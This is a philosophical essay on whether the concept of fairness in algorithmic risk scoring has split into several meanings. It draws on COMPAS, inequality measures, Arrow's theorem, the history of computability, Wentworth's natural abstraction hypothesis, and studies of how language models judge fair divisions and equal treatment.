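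In a footnote, Gallie suspects that no purely descriptive concept meets his conditions. If we can classify some facts in several ways, he thinks it absurd to insist on one without a reason from evidence or method. Insisting is not absurd when the word is a form of praise, because one description may persuade people better than another. We can test this claim about value words as a class by looking at descriptive words.

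### A shared core

*Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 1958) distinguishes the concept of justice from a particular conception of it, set out in two principles. Roughly, everyone should have the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for all, and inequalities are acceptable only if they work to everyone's advantage and the positions they attach to are open to all. A utilitarian who rejects both principles still has the concept of justice, and so can disagree with Rawls about what is just.

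According to *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter on AI ethics, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that justice and fairness combine a constant precept, "Treat like cases alike", with a varying criterion for which cases are alike. The precept could be the shared part of fairness. The chapter gives the example of a system that sends every speeding driver the same fine, including one who was rushing to see a sick relative in hospital. People who disagree about fining that driver can all say that they want like cases treated alike.

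On this account, ProPublica and Northpointe shared a concept of fairness but held different conceptions of it, because they disagreed only about which defendants were alike. This describes the dispute better than ambiguity does, because it explains why each side thought the other was wrong.

But the shared part contains very little, and people may not agree even on that. Mulligan and colleagues quote a senior judge, interviewed by the ethnographer Angèle Christin, who said that the same judge might decide the same case completely differently two weeks later. "Is that justice?" the judge asked. "I think it is." Perhaps the judge thought that no two hearings are really alike, but then the precept would permit anything. If a shared core can contain so little, we could find one for many pairs of different concepts. We would then be choosing partly how to count when we speak of one concept with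 two conceptions rather than two related concepts.

Ronald Dworkin, who also distinguished concepts from conceptions, proposed a way to choose between conceptions. In a passage that Knight quotes, he writes that a defence of a conception of equality or liberty "must draw on values beyond itself". According to a review of his *Justice for Hedgehogs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he wanted philosophers to stop trying to define moral language and instead interpret moral concepts in the light of values.

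We can try this on COMPAS using Blackstone's ratio, which Mulligan and colleagues mention. This is the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Blackstone was writing about guilt, not prediction, but suppose a court treats one needless detention as ten times as bad as one mistaken release. It should then detain a defendant only if the chance of reoffending is above 10/11, or about 91%. In the data that Flores and colleagues analysed, police rearrested about three-quarters of defendants with high scores, so a high score alone would not justify detention. A court that used only these risk categories would flag nobody, which would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

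The court can then use a value from outside the dispute to decide what to do, without deciding which conception of fairness is right. Dworkin's method won't always make this possible. If a flag led to something milder than detention, such as a weekly phone call, the court would have no reason to use so high a cut-off, and the conflict would return.

### Fairness as a measurement or a political choice

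Social scientists often study constructs, which are things they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. They measure constructs through things they can observe, such as income. The measure can miss part of the construct, as income does for a wealthy artist who earns little. Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), argue that fairness is also a construct and that the statistical criteria are only ways of measuring it. They think the COMPAS debate was really about different theoretical understandings of fairness, though it seemed to be about formulas, and that the mathematics hid this choice of values from the people it affected. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) similarly argues that researchers often start measuring unfairness before they have properly specified what it means in the setting they are studying.

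Jacobs and Wallach also say that good measures of the same construct should closely agree. Measures of socioeconomic status mostly do, because people with high incomes tend to have more wealth and education. Fairness criteria, however, can conflict. Adjusting a calibrated score to satisfy equalized odds usually makes it miscalibrated, which gives us reason to suspect that the two criteria don't measure the same construct.

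They could reply that the criteria measure different understandings of fairness and so don't have to agree. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether "fairness" has one precise meaning, because the measurements would conflict in the same way if the word named one construct with several understandings or several different constructs.

Each criterion favours somebody's interests, so Wong thinks that researchers should not choose one on everyone's behalf. He adapts a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for deciding which health care to provide when there isn't enough for everyone. The people who choose a criterion must publish it and their reasons for it, which must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Others must be able to appeal, the decision-makers must be able to revise their choice, and a public body must enforce these rules. Wong also favours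 a stricter test for the reasons, under which the best choice is the one most acceptable to the people who will like it least.

This may be a good way for a city or a court system to choose a criterion, but it isn't evidence that the word has split. Wong assumes that the disagreement is intractable and that the preferences on each side are justifiable. He also claims that, because of the theorems, any definition of fairness can always be contested by appeal to another. But a conflict with a criterion that has no moral weight gives nobody a good reason to contest a definition. A public decision can settle what a court will do without settling what "fair" means, much as a legislature can set the voting age without discovering when people become adults.

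Wong's procedure is also supposed to be fair, and it can work only if people who disagree about error rates mostly agree about what makes a procedure fair. If they do, they agree on more than their dispute over COMPAS suggests, although someone could reply that "fair" has a separate sense for procedures.

### Measures of inequality

"Inequality" has also acquired several precise definitions. Take two groups of four people with the same total income of 20.

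| | Incomes 2, 6, 6, 6 | Incomes 4, 4, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Poorest person's share of the total | 10% | 20% |
| Richest person's share of the total | 30% | 40% |

The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two people's incomes, divided by the mean income. To calculate it, we compare everyone with everyone, including themselves, which makes 16 comparisons. In each group, the incomes differ by 4 in 6 of these comparisons and are equal in the rest, so the average difference is 1.5. Half of that is 0.75, and dividing by the mean income of 5 gives each group a Gini coefficient of 0.15.

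By this measure, the groups are equally unequal. Someone who worries about people being left behind will call the first group more unequal, because its poorest member has only a tenth of the income, while someone who worries about the power of the rich will call the second more unequal. Neither is mistaken, and the ordinary meaning of "inequality" does not seem to favour either view.

Yet the measures agree on many comparisons. Suppose the person with 8 gives 1 to somebody with 4, leaving 4, 4, 5 and 7. The Gini coefficient falls to 0.125, the richest share falls to 35%, and the poorest share stays at 20%. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson showed that a large family of measures must agree whenever transfers from richer to poorer people can turn one distribution into another. They can disagree only about pairs like the two in the table, where such transfers can't turn either distribution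 into the other. The idea of inequality that these measures share is therefore enough to rank many distributions before anyone has chosen a measure, whereas "treat like cases alike" can't be used to rank any predictors until someone says which cases are alike.

The measures also share a goal, since 5, 5, 5, 5 is perfectly equal under all of them. They differ only in how far from equal they rate other distributions. Rival fairness criteria have different goals, which a predictor usually cannot meet at the same time. So a word can split in meaning without any impossibility theorem, and the split in "inequality" is milder than the one in "fairness" would be.

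### Arrow's theorem

"The candidate the voters prefer" can also mean different candidates under different voting rules. Suppose nine people vote on candidates A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. If the candidate with the most first places wins, A wins with four. If the candidate with the fewest first places drops out and the other two face each other, B's two supporters move to C, who beats A by 5 to 4. If the winner is the candidate who beats each of the others in a direct contest, B wins, by 5 to 4 against A and 6 to 3 against C.

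We might hope to find a rule that is better than all the others. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that limits this hope. It concerns rules that turn every possible combination of voters' rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, but finitely many, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
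- The group's order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails because it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three councillors follow Wong's advice and debate which fairness criterion to adopt, but then vote. One ranks calibration first, equalized odds second and demographic parity third. Another's order is equalized odds, demographic parity, calibration, and the last's is demographic parity, calibration, equalized odds. The council prefers calibration to equalized odds, equalized odds to demographic parity, and demographic parity to calibration, each by two votes to one. Awarding points for each place would avoid such cycles, but then the group's order of two options can depend on where people rank a third.

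As in the fairness theorems, each condition looks reasonable, but no voting rule meets them all except in special cases. With only two options, majority voting meets every condition. It also does so for an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line, such as from low taxes to high, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Whether one of these cases applies, like whether base rates are equal, depends on the circumstances and not on the designer.

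Arrow's theorem also differs from the fairness theorems in how often the conflict occurs. A voting rule fails Arrow's test if it violates one of his conditions for even one possible combination of rankings, so a town could use majority voting for decades without such a combination coming up. The conflict between calibration and equalized odds arises in every population where base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

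People also treat Arrow's conditions differently from fairness criteria, and this difference matters more for the meaning of words. Nobody defends "no dictators" as the true definition of a democratic choice against people who favour unanimity. People who accept Arrow's conditions generally want all of them at once, so his theorem looks like bad news about a single ideal, as on the dilemma reading of fairness. Others reject the condition about pairs of options as too strict, which resembles the single-criterion reading. It would be strange to conclude that "democratic" has three senses, one for each condition. But if a conflict between criteria were enough to show that there are several concepts of fairness, Arrow's theorem would show the same about democracy. The example of the nine voters, which needs only counting, is better evidence that a phrase has several meanings.

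### A word that converged and a word that split

In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted a precise definition of what someone can calculate by following fixed rules, without insight or luck. Alonzo Church defined it with a system for rewriting formulas. Kurt Gödel, developing an idea of Jacques Herbrand's, used systems of equations. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. The definitions look very different, but Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing soon proved that they define the same set of functions.

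Gödel doubted Church's proposal, and even whether his own equations captured the whole idea, until he read Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating. Agreement between the definitions had not been enough to convince him, so the case for the definition rested on Turing's explanation as well as on the proofs of equivalence.

Church, Gödel and Turing defined computability from different starting points, and their definitions turned out to pick out the same set of functions. Almost the opposite happened with fairness. Test designers and computer scientists had the same starting point and arrived at the same list of criteria, but the criteria on that list are not equivalent to each other.

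The history of computability also counts against an argument by Mulligan and colleagues. They say that fairness has no single, universally natural conception, because people have to work to create and maintain any meaning the word has. Defining computability took a great deal of work too, yet nearly everyone accepts the resulting definition.

Few words have kept a single meaning when made precise, as "computable" did, and some have split even in the exact sciences. Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) gives the example of "mass". In Newton's physics, mass is momentum divided by velocity and is also the same for every observer. In Einstein's special relativity, no quantity has both properties. Momentum divided by velocity is relativistic mass, which depends on how fast the object is moving relative to the observer, and the quantity that is the same for every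 observer is rest mass.

An object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, which was too little for Newton to notice. Field argued that Newton's usage didn't determine which quantity he was referring to, and that his word "mass" "partially denoted" both. On this view, a sentence of Newton's is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither. Some philosophers replied that Newton was referring to rest mass, which is like saying that "fairness" refers to a single criterion.

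If Field is right, a descriptive word split in much the way "fairness" is supposed to have split. People had applied two requirements to what they took to be one thing, and no single thing could meet both. They could use the word without trouble for two centuries because the difference was negligible in every case they encountered.

Most physicists now use "mass" to mean rest mass and describe everything else in terms of energy, and nobody has lost anything by it. By contrast, if a standards body ruled that "fair" means calibrated, defendants whom a court wrongly detained would still have the same complaint but would need another word for it.

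### Value words as a class

These examples don't support the claim that words split because they express values. "Mass" and "algorithm" split without expressing any, while people who accept Arrow's conditions can treat them as demands of a single ideal. A simpler explanation covers both "mass" and "fairness". People apply a word using several tests that give the same answer in the cases they usually meet, or that differ in ways they can't detect. The word splits when somebody states the tests exactly and looks at a case where they give different answers. This can happen to any word with more than one test. Value words may be more likely to split, because they often have many loosely stated tests, but nobody has counted how often each kind of word does.

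Value words seem harder to repair after they split. Gallie's account helps to explain why: giving up the word means giving up a way of praising or complaining, so neither side will let the other keep it. But the difficulty may depend more on the stakes than on whether the word expresses a value. Astronomers and the public argued for years over whether Pluto was a planet, though little depended on the answer except pride and the content of textbooks. Jacobs and Wallach count race and gender among essentially contested constructs, and much in law and institutions depends on those words. If they are right, Gallie was wrong to suspect that only words of praise could be contested in this way, though someone could defend him by denying that "race" and "gender" are purely descriptive.

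The sample is also small and far from random. It includes "fairness", "inequality" and collective choice because economists and computer scientists needed formulas for them, and words that people need formulas for are more likely than most to end up with several. Programmers and legislators haven't had to define "cruelty" or "generosity" by formula. Until someone states rival definitions of words like these and compares them with how people use the words, we can't tell whether they would split like "mass", converge like "computable", or do neither.

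## Whether a learner could find a privileged meaning

Anyone who tries to define "computable" precisely ends up with the same set of functions. A privileged meaning of "fairness" would be a precise meaning with a better claim to the word than its rivals, for reasons that don't depend on who is choosing. Test designers, philosophers and survey participants haven't agreed on one. Perhaps a better learner, such as a machine trained on millions of decisions and what people wrote about them, would find it.

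A meaning could be privileged because different learners converge on it, because it is the simplest candidate, or because it best predicts how people use the word. A meaning can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, competent astronomers all come to classify the Earth as a planet, along with Mars, but someone who wants to predict how medieval writers used "planet" has to include the Sun and the Moon and leave out the Earth.

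### Natural abstractions

The AI researcher John Wentworth has developed the idea of convergence furthest, because he hopes that machines will learn the concepts people care about. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth 2021), holds that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

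Wentworth's standard example, repeated in *The Plan* (2025), is a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict what the gas will do. An alien or a superintelligent machine would have to rely on the same three numbers. The concept "tree" may work similarly. The positions of a tree's cells have no detectable effect at a distance, and Wentworth points out in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that many neural networks trained only to predict develop a simple internal signal for trees. He gave a 70% chance that such systems would also develop a simple representation of human values.

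*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two learners' concepts must match. A latent is a hidden variable that a learner uses to explain what it observes, such as the bias of a die. Suppose we roll a die 1,000 times and split the rolls into two halves. Once we know the bias, we learn nothing more about the second half from the first, a condition called mediation. We can also estimate the bias closely from either half alone, a condition called redundancy. A latent that meets both conditions is natural.

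Suppose that two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's, whatever his is. Bob's latent must contain any information that the two observations share, and this includes Alice's latent, because she can work it out from either observation alone. If she could not work it out from one of the observations, Bob could use that observation as his latent, which would satisfy mediation, and Alice's latent would not be a function of his.

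Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires some feature that both observations share with certainty, and nothing else may connect them.

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss fairness, but we can apply their conditions to it. Sufficiency has the form of mediation, since it requires group and outcome to be independent given the score. Separation has the same form, with the outcome as the mediator between group and score, so mediation doesn't single out sufficiency. For a score to be a natural latent over group and outcome, it must also satisfy redundancy, which means we could work it out from the group alone and from the outcome alone. If both groups contain positives and negatives, only a constant score meets this condition, and a constant score satisfies mediation only if base rates are equal. With two equally large groups and base rates of 51% and 39%, it falls short of mediation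 by only about 0.01 bits, so the approximate natural latent here is a score that carries no information about group or outcome.

The theory is also young. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on it full-time.

### What ordinary training converges on

Learners converge on a fairness criterion in one respect. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved that in ordinary training, where a program adjusts its scores only to make them more accurate, the scores approach sufficiency and calibration within groups as they approach the best possible accuracy.

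In Fleisher's college example, 70% of the men with a score of 7 graduate, but only 60% of the women with that score do. If we read the 7 as a probability of 0.7, lowering these women's scores to 0.6 reduces their average squared error by 0.1², or 0.01. This miscalibration is an inaccuracy, so training tends to remove it if the program can tell men from women, either directly or from other features in the records.

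For squared error, Liu and colleagues prove that a score's sufficiency gap is at most 4√e, where e is the amount by which the score's average squared error exceeds that of the best possible score based on each person's record and group. The sufficiency gap is the average difference between the share of positives among everyone with a person's score and the share among members of that person's group with the same score. If e is 0.0001, the gap is at most 4 percentage points, but if e is 0.01, the bound is 40 points, which guarantees very little. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up a share q of the population, the bound is 2√(e/q), so when e is 0.0001, it is under 3 points for a group that is half the population and 20 points for a group that is 1%.

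Training doesn't bring scores closer to separation or demographic parity in the same way. Suppose two equally large groups have base rates of 51% and 39%, each 6 points from the overall rate of 45%, and even the best possible predictor leaves 80% of the variance in outcomes unexplained. Liu and colleagues' result then implies that this predictor's average score for group members with a given outcome differs from its average for everyone with that outcome by at least 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points, averaged over groups and outcomes, a gap that more training examples can't remove.

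Liu and colleagues checked these results with logistic regression, a simple, standard method, on census records of 48,842 people and on ProPublica's Florida data. In the census data, the scores were roughly calibrated by sex and by race, and only slightly less so when the program was not given that attribute. As they added training examples, the sufficiency gap shrank but the separation gap did not.

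This is convergence on a property of accurate scores, not on a concept of fairness. A program that learns to forecast rain in two towns will also tend towards sufficiency, and nobody would say it has learned what fairness is. The result also depends on the goal of training. If the program also had to keep false positive rates equal, it would settle on different scores. Liu and colleagues would accept calibration as the standard of fairness only where we already trust ordinary training to give fair results with enough data. They also point out that giving everyone their group's base rate as a score satisfies calibration, although they call such a score "pathological".

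Someone who thinks fairness requires calibration could reply that a predictor's whole purpose is accuracy. On this view, a failure of sufficiency means that the predictor has done its job worse for one group than it could have. This is why calibration has appealed to so many people who build and study tests. A requirement can also still be one of fairness if good predictors meet it automatically, just as an accurate scale gives every customer the correct weight without anyone trying to be fair. But the reply assumes that a fair prediction is one that is as accurate as possible for everyone, and people who defend equal error rates reject that assumption. Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't support either side.

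### Concepts that depend on the learner

In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter doubts that "justice" is as natural as "tree". A concept that any learner could recover has to depend mostly on the thing it describes, but human ideas of justice probably also depend on social instincts shaped by a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. The commenter allows that game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another, may contain some natural abstractions related to justice.

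Another commenter argues that concepts depend on people's tasks and tools. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a journey by imagining a reference island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies, although it sometimes did not exist. The navigators had just as much trouble with the anthropologists' maps, even though both groups knew about the same sea.

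Wentworth replies that values and circumstances affect which abstractions a person uses, but not which ones are available. He expects these abstractions to be roughly discrete, so that no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to "tree" without being identical to it. If so, people can learn a word from a few examples because there are few meanings to choose from.

If this is right, the hypothesis could be true even if "fairness" has split into more than one meaning. A judge who has only the score and a defendant who knows the outcome might each use a different natural abstraction, as the navigators and the anthropologists perhaps did. But the criteria themselves seem to form a continuous range. Pleiss and colleagues equalise weighted totals of false positives and false negatives, and the weights can be anything, so the criteria run from counting only false positives to counting only false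 negatives, with no obvious gaps.

### The simplest candidate

In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of how a word can refer to one thing when its use fits several. For example, everything anyone has so far called "green" is also "green if first seen before 2100, and otherwise blue", but "green" doesn't mean this. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use well enough. Roughly, a property is more natural if it has a shorter definition in terms of the most basic properties.

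The definitions of the statistical criteria are easy to compare, although Lewis was not writing about such criteria. In them, ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar (|) means "among people with the same".

| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity, for scores | R ⊥ A |
| Separation | R ⊥ A \| Y |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A \| R |

Demographic parity is the simplest criterion, but Hedden says many writers reject it because it ignores base rates. Under Lewis's account, we don't have to accept it, since a candidate meaning has to fit how the word is used before its naturalness counts. If we set demographic parity aside, separation and sufficiency remain. Swapping R and Y turns one into the other, so simplicity can't decide between them.

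A court has to act on the risk score R before it knows the outcome Y. This is a reason to prefer sufficiency, but only from the court's point of view, since people who complain about a score usually do so later, when they know the outcome.

Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary. Let W be 1 when the prediction about a person is wrong. Equal accuracy is then W ⊥ A, which is as short as demographic parity. Let F be 1 when the predictor wrongly flags someone, and Amsterdam's false positive share becomes F ⊥ A. Lewis could answer that only definitions in the most basic terms count, and he thought physics was the best guide to those terms. But "race" and "reoffends" would need enormously long definitions in the language of particles and fields, so an extra condition would barely change the length of a fairness definition.

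A real learner doesn't start from physics. One of Wentworth's commenters suggests that learners will give the shortest labels to the concepts they use most often. If so, a program used mainly to set insurance premiums might find sufficiency simplest, while one used mainly to draft appeals for wrongly detained defendants might have a short label for F. The simplest meaning would then depend on the learner and its purpose, so simplicity would not give "fairness" a privileged meaning.

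### Predicting how people use the word

A learner could instead look for the meaning that best predicts what people say. According to *Alignment By Default*, predicting people is not enough to identify their values. A perfect molecule-by-molecule simulation of a group of people would predict everything they said and did about their values, but it would not show which part of the simulation was those values. Wentworth thinks finding that part is the hard step.

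A further problem with "fair" is that the best predictor of what people say need not give the word a single meaning. Suppose that in a collection of text, 60% of the writers who call a risk score fair mean calibration, and 40% mean error rates. A program that applies one meaning to every writer does best with calibration, but it misreads 40% of them. A program that uses context to infer which meaning each writer intends will make fewer mistakes. It might predict that Northpointe's statisticians will explain "fair" by the reliability of a flag, and ProPublica's reporters by the number of people wrongly flagged. Training therefore rewards the program for learning which writers use which meaning. Different programs could learn almost the same pattern without any of them finding a privileged meaning.

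The same thing can happen with natural latents. Suppose each writer judges two calibrated scores with unequal error rates, one for bail and one for loans. Half the writers call the bail score fair, half call the loan score fair, and 90% of writers give both scores the same verdict. The learner could explain this by assuming that each writer belongs to one of two camps. Within each camp, the two verdicts could be independent, and either verdict alone would identify the writer's camp about 95% of the time. So the variable closest to a natural latent in these data would describe the writers, whereas fairness is supposed to be a property of the scores.

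The majority meaning isn't privileged either, because it depends on whose writing the learner reads. Fairness would probably mean calibration more often in text from test publishers, and error rates more often in text from public defenders. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if powerful people use it, because others then need it to predict what will happen, and Wentworth agrees. If Congress wrote predictive parity into law as the definition of a fair risk score, every learner that predicts court rulings would need the concept. But critics could still reasonably call the law unfair, because a learner's success in predicting rulings doesn't show that the law is fair.

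The way people use a word could still select one meaning. Mathematicians, for example, vary very little in how they use "computable". The record of disputes over tests and risk scores makes it unlikely that people use "fair" that consistently.

### Labels that fit every criterion

Training a learner only on cases that everyone agrees about may not settle this disagreement, because such cases can fit more than one meaning of "fair". In an invented example, each training case has two groups of 100 people, and a predictor gives everyone a score of 0.7 or 0.2 and flags those with 0.7. In every case that people labelled "fair", the groups have the same joint distribution of score and outcome, so all the fractions in their tables are the same. The cases labelled "unfair" violate every criterion.

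After training, the learner gets three new cases. Group a is the same as before, but group b now has a base rate of 30%.

| | Group a, and both groups in the fair training cases | New case 1, group b | New case 2, group b | New case 3, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| People flagged | 40 | 20 | 35 | **40** |
| Flagged people who are positive | 28 | 14 | 21 | 24 |
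| False positive rate | 20% | 9% | **20%** | 23% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 53% | **30%** | 20% |
| Share of flagged people who are positive | 70% | **70%** | 60% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged people who are positive | 20% | **20%** | 14% | 10% |

The first new case satisfies only sufficiency, the second only equalized odds, and the third only demographic parity. Three learners that each took "fair" to mean a different one of these criteria would agree on every training case and disagree on all three new ones. A fourth learner might conclude that a predictor is fair only when the groups are alike in every respect, and it would call all three new cases unfair. That conclusion matches the dilemma reading and fits the labels as well as the others do.

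More training cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because the learner needs labels for cases with unequal base rates, which are the cases people disagree about. Without such labels, its choice depends on its tendencies. A learner that tends toward short formulas might choose demographic parity.

*Alignment By Default* describes how vague labels might be good enough. If a system has already learned a concept from other data, it can use that concept to interpret the labels, even if they also fit many others. A system that already had a single concept of fairness could apply it to the new cases, but one that had learned only how different people use the word would have to decide whose meaning the labels expressed. Wentworth gave this approach only a 10–20% chance of working for human values in general, even if the system already has a simple representation of them.

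People may be in a similar position. Children probably learn "fair" from simple cases, such as sharing sweets between friends with equal claims. Equal shares, equal treatment of like cases and freedom from favouritism usually coincide there, so a speaker could learn the word well without settling what it requires when base rates differ. Nobody has shown that people learn the word this way, but it would explain why the students in Kandul and colleagues' study changed their criterion so readily after a few questions.

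### A concept with no instances

Wentworth gave a quick test for natural abstractions in the discussion under the same post. He asks whether people can usually tell what he means from a few examples, without a formal definition. A commenter objected that a concept can pass this test even if nothing could ever fall under it. The commenter's example was a voting rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions. People feel they can imagine such a rule, although Arrow proved that none exists.

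Wentworth accepted that a high-level model, one that leaves out the details, can describe something that no arrangement of the details could produce. He added that we should never find data supporting such a thing. For example, no real voting system will behave as if it met all of Arrow's conditions.

Neither of them mentioned fairness, but a predictor that is fair in every sense is a similar concept. We can describe one for Florida's defendants, even though no imperfect predictor could satisfy both calibration and equalized odds there. The concepts differ in that no voting rule for three or more options satisfies Arrow's conditions, while a predictor can satisfy all the usual fairness criteria if base rates are equal, as the fair training cases in the example above do. A learner could therefore form the concept from real instances, then apply it where nothing fits it.

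This supports the dilemma reading by showing how "fair" could express one concept that people learn from examples, even if no available predictor in a disputed case is fair. But it doesn't help a court choose between predictors that all fall short. To rank them, the concept would also have to specify which departures from fairness are worse, and people can't learn that from cases with no departures.

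### A deeper concept

The best case for a privileged meaning is that it could be a deeper concept of fairness, not any one of the criteria, and that this concept could explain when each criterion matters and how much. Temperature is a useful comparison. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two fixed points disagree slightly in between. Physicists found a quantity that explained what both instruments were responding to and why they diverged, rather than concluding that "temperature" had one meaning for mercury and another for alcohol.

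One candidate is Long's view that a fair procedure gives everyone's interests their proper weight. Calibration would then matter because a court that overestimates one group's risk gives too little weight to the liberty of that group's members. A gap in error rates would matter when it came from carelessness, as with the lazy coin labeller, but not when one group contained more clear cases. Neither criterion would matter for towns in a rain forecast, because towns have no interests. This sketch doesn't determine how much weight is proper, and people who disagree about error rates may disagree about that too.

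Wentworth's own examples give some support to this approach. People used the word "tree" successfully long before they knew what trees were made of, and when microscopes showed that wood contains cells, they kept using the word for the same things. His discussion of American property law is less clear. Landowners controlled the space above their land to an unlimited height until the law changed to let aeroplanes through. A commenter took this to show that people redefine concepts to suit their values, but Wentworth thinks the old rule was only a poor attempt to define a concept that people already had. If he is right, the fairness criteria may also be poor attempts to define a concept we already have. But it is hard to believe that anyone's concept of ownership had settled the question of air travel before there were aeroplanes, and our concept of fairness may not have settled questions about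 calibrated scores either.

A learner would need more than scores, outcomes and groups to find a deeper concept of fairness, because a table of data about defendants can be identical to one about rainy days. It would have to know what being flagged does to a person, why the base rates differ, and what else the decision-maker could have done. It would also need many cases in which the criteria conflict, with judgments from people who understand the numbers and have nothing to gain from the answer. Most existing surveys don't provide these.

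The two conditions for a natural latent suggest a test, although no source proposes it for fairness. The learner should recover the same concept from judgments about bail alone as from judgments about loans alone. Once it knows how the concept applies to a case, knowing the speaker's camp should add little to its prediction of the speaker's verdict. The concept should also predict judgments of a kind the learner has never seen, such as those about university admissions, better than a record of what each speaker means by "fair" does. If the learner found two concepts that each passed the test in one camp and failed it in the other, that would be good evidence that the word now has two meanings.

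A machine might fail this test even if people share a deeper concept. In the discussion under *The Plan*, a commenter argues that concepts such as "love" and "humor" may be natural for human minds but much less so for machines. If fairness is another such concept, a machine would have to learn it from human judgments and could not independently check it against the world, as it can with temperature. Researchers would also have trouble recognising the concept inside the machine. Wentworth writes that natural latents help explain what information a learner needs to pass around, but explain much less about how the learner represents it.

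## How language models use and represent fairness

Large language models learn to predict text, including much of what lawyers, statisticians and journalists have written about fairness. Researchers can give a model the same case hundreds of times and examine the calculations behind its answers. If a model had one precise meaning of "fair", it would judge the same facts the same way in any wording or language. It would apply the same standard to loans, bail and job interviews, although its verdicts could differ where those settings differ in relevant ways. A single internal feature would also drive these verdicts, so strengthening or weakening it would change them all.

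No published experiment appears to have tested this with calibration, equalized odds and demographic parity. Researchers have tested parts of it with other standards, such as rules for dividing goods and the principle that social groups should be treated equally.

### Dividing goods

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 for the fairest way to divide goods among a few people. They gave each model ten problems, 100 times each, and compared the results with people's answers from a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe. In one problem, three people must share three items and 5 units of money. The table shows what each item is worth to each person.

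| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose each person gets the item with their own number. If the money goes to person 2, everyone's payoff is 45, but person 3 envies person 1, because item 1 is worth 50 to person 3. If the money goes to person 3, nobody envies anybody, but the payoffs are 45, 40 and 50. So whoever divides the goods has to choose between equal payoffs and freedom from envy.

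About 55% of people chose the equal division and 13% chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division 8 times in 100, Gemini 1.5 Pro twice, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never. Gemini proposed the envy-free one 4 times, and the other models never did. The next table gives the results for all ten problems. Its rows overlap because one division can meet several standards.

| Share of answers that met each standard | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 |
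|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs as equal as possible | 31% | 9% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Envy-free | 44% | 41% | 51% | 39% | 26% |
| Worst-off person gets as much as possible | 34% | 33% | 24% | 14% | 14% |

These figures suggest that the models give equality much less weight than people do. But when Hosseini and Khanna let the models choose from a menu of four or five divisions, GPT-4o picked the equal one in more than 60% of its answers to each of the five problems. One of these was the problem above, where it had proposed the equal division only 8% of the time. Claude picked the equal division in more than 70% of its answers to every problem except the one above. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it, and Gemini most often chose the division with the highest total value.

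GPT-4o and Claude seem to have had trouble finding equal divisions rather than to have rejected them. One problem had 28 envy-free divisions but only one equal division. The models' explanations show that they often gave out items one at a time to people who valued them highly, which seldom produces equal payoffs. Even when Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o that it cared about equality, it found the most equal division only about 17% of the time. Newer models may be better at finding such divisions, so these results may no longer hold.

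The menu is a better guide to what a model treats as fair, but the models' answers still varied with the prompt. Telling them how many people had chosen each division changed which one the models chose most often. The order in which the prompts listed the goods or the people also affected the divisions the models proposed.

### Equal treatment and group differences

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya et al., 2026) tested six newer models on 697 pairs of people with identical qualifications, such as a white man and a Black working-class woman. The researchers asked each model who was likely to be chosen, for example for a job interview, and who should be. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the employer would pick the white candidate but recommended the other. GPT-5.5 gave both candidates the same verdict on both questions.

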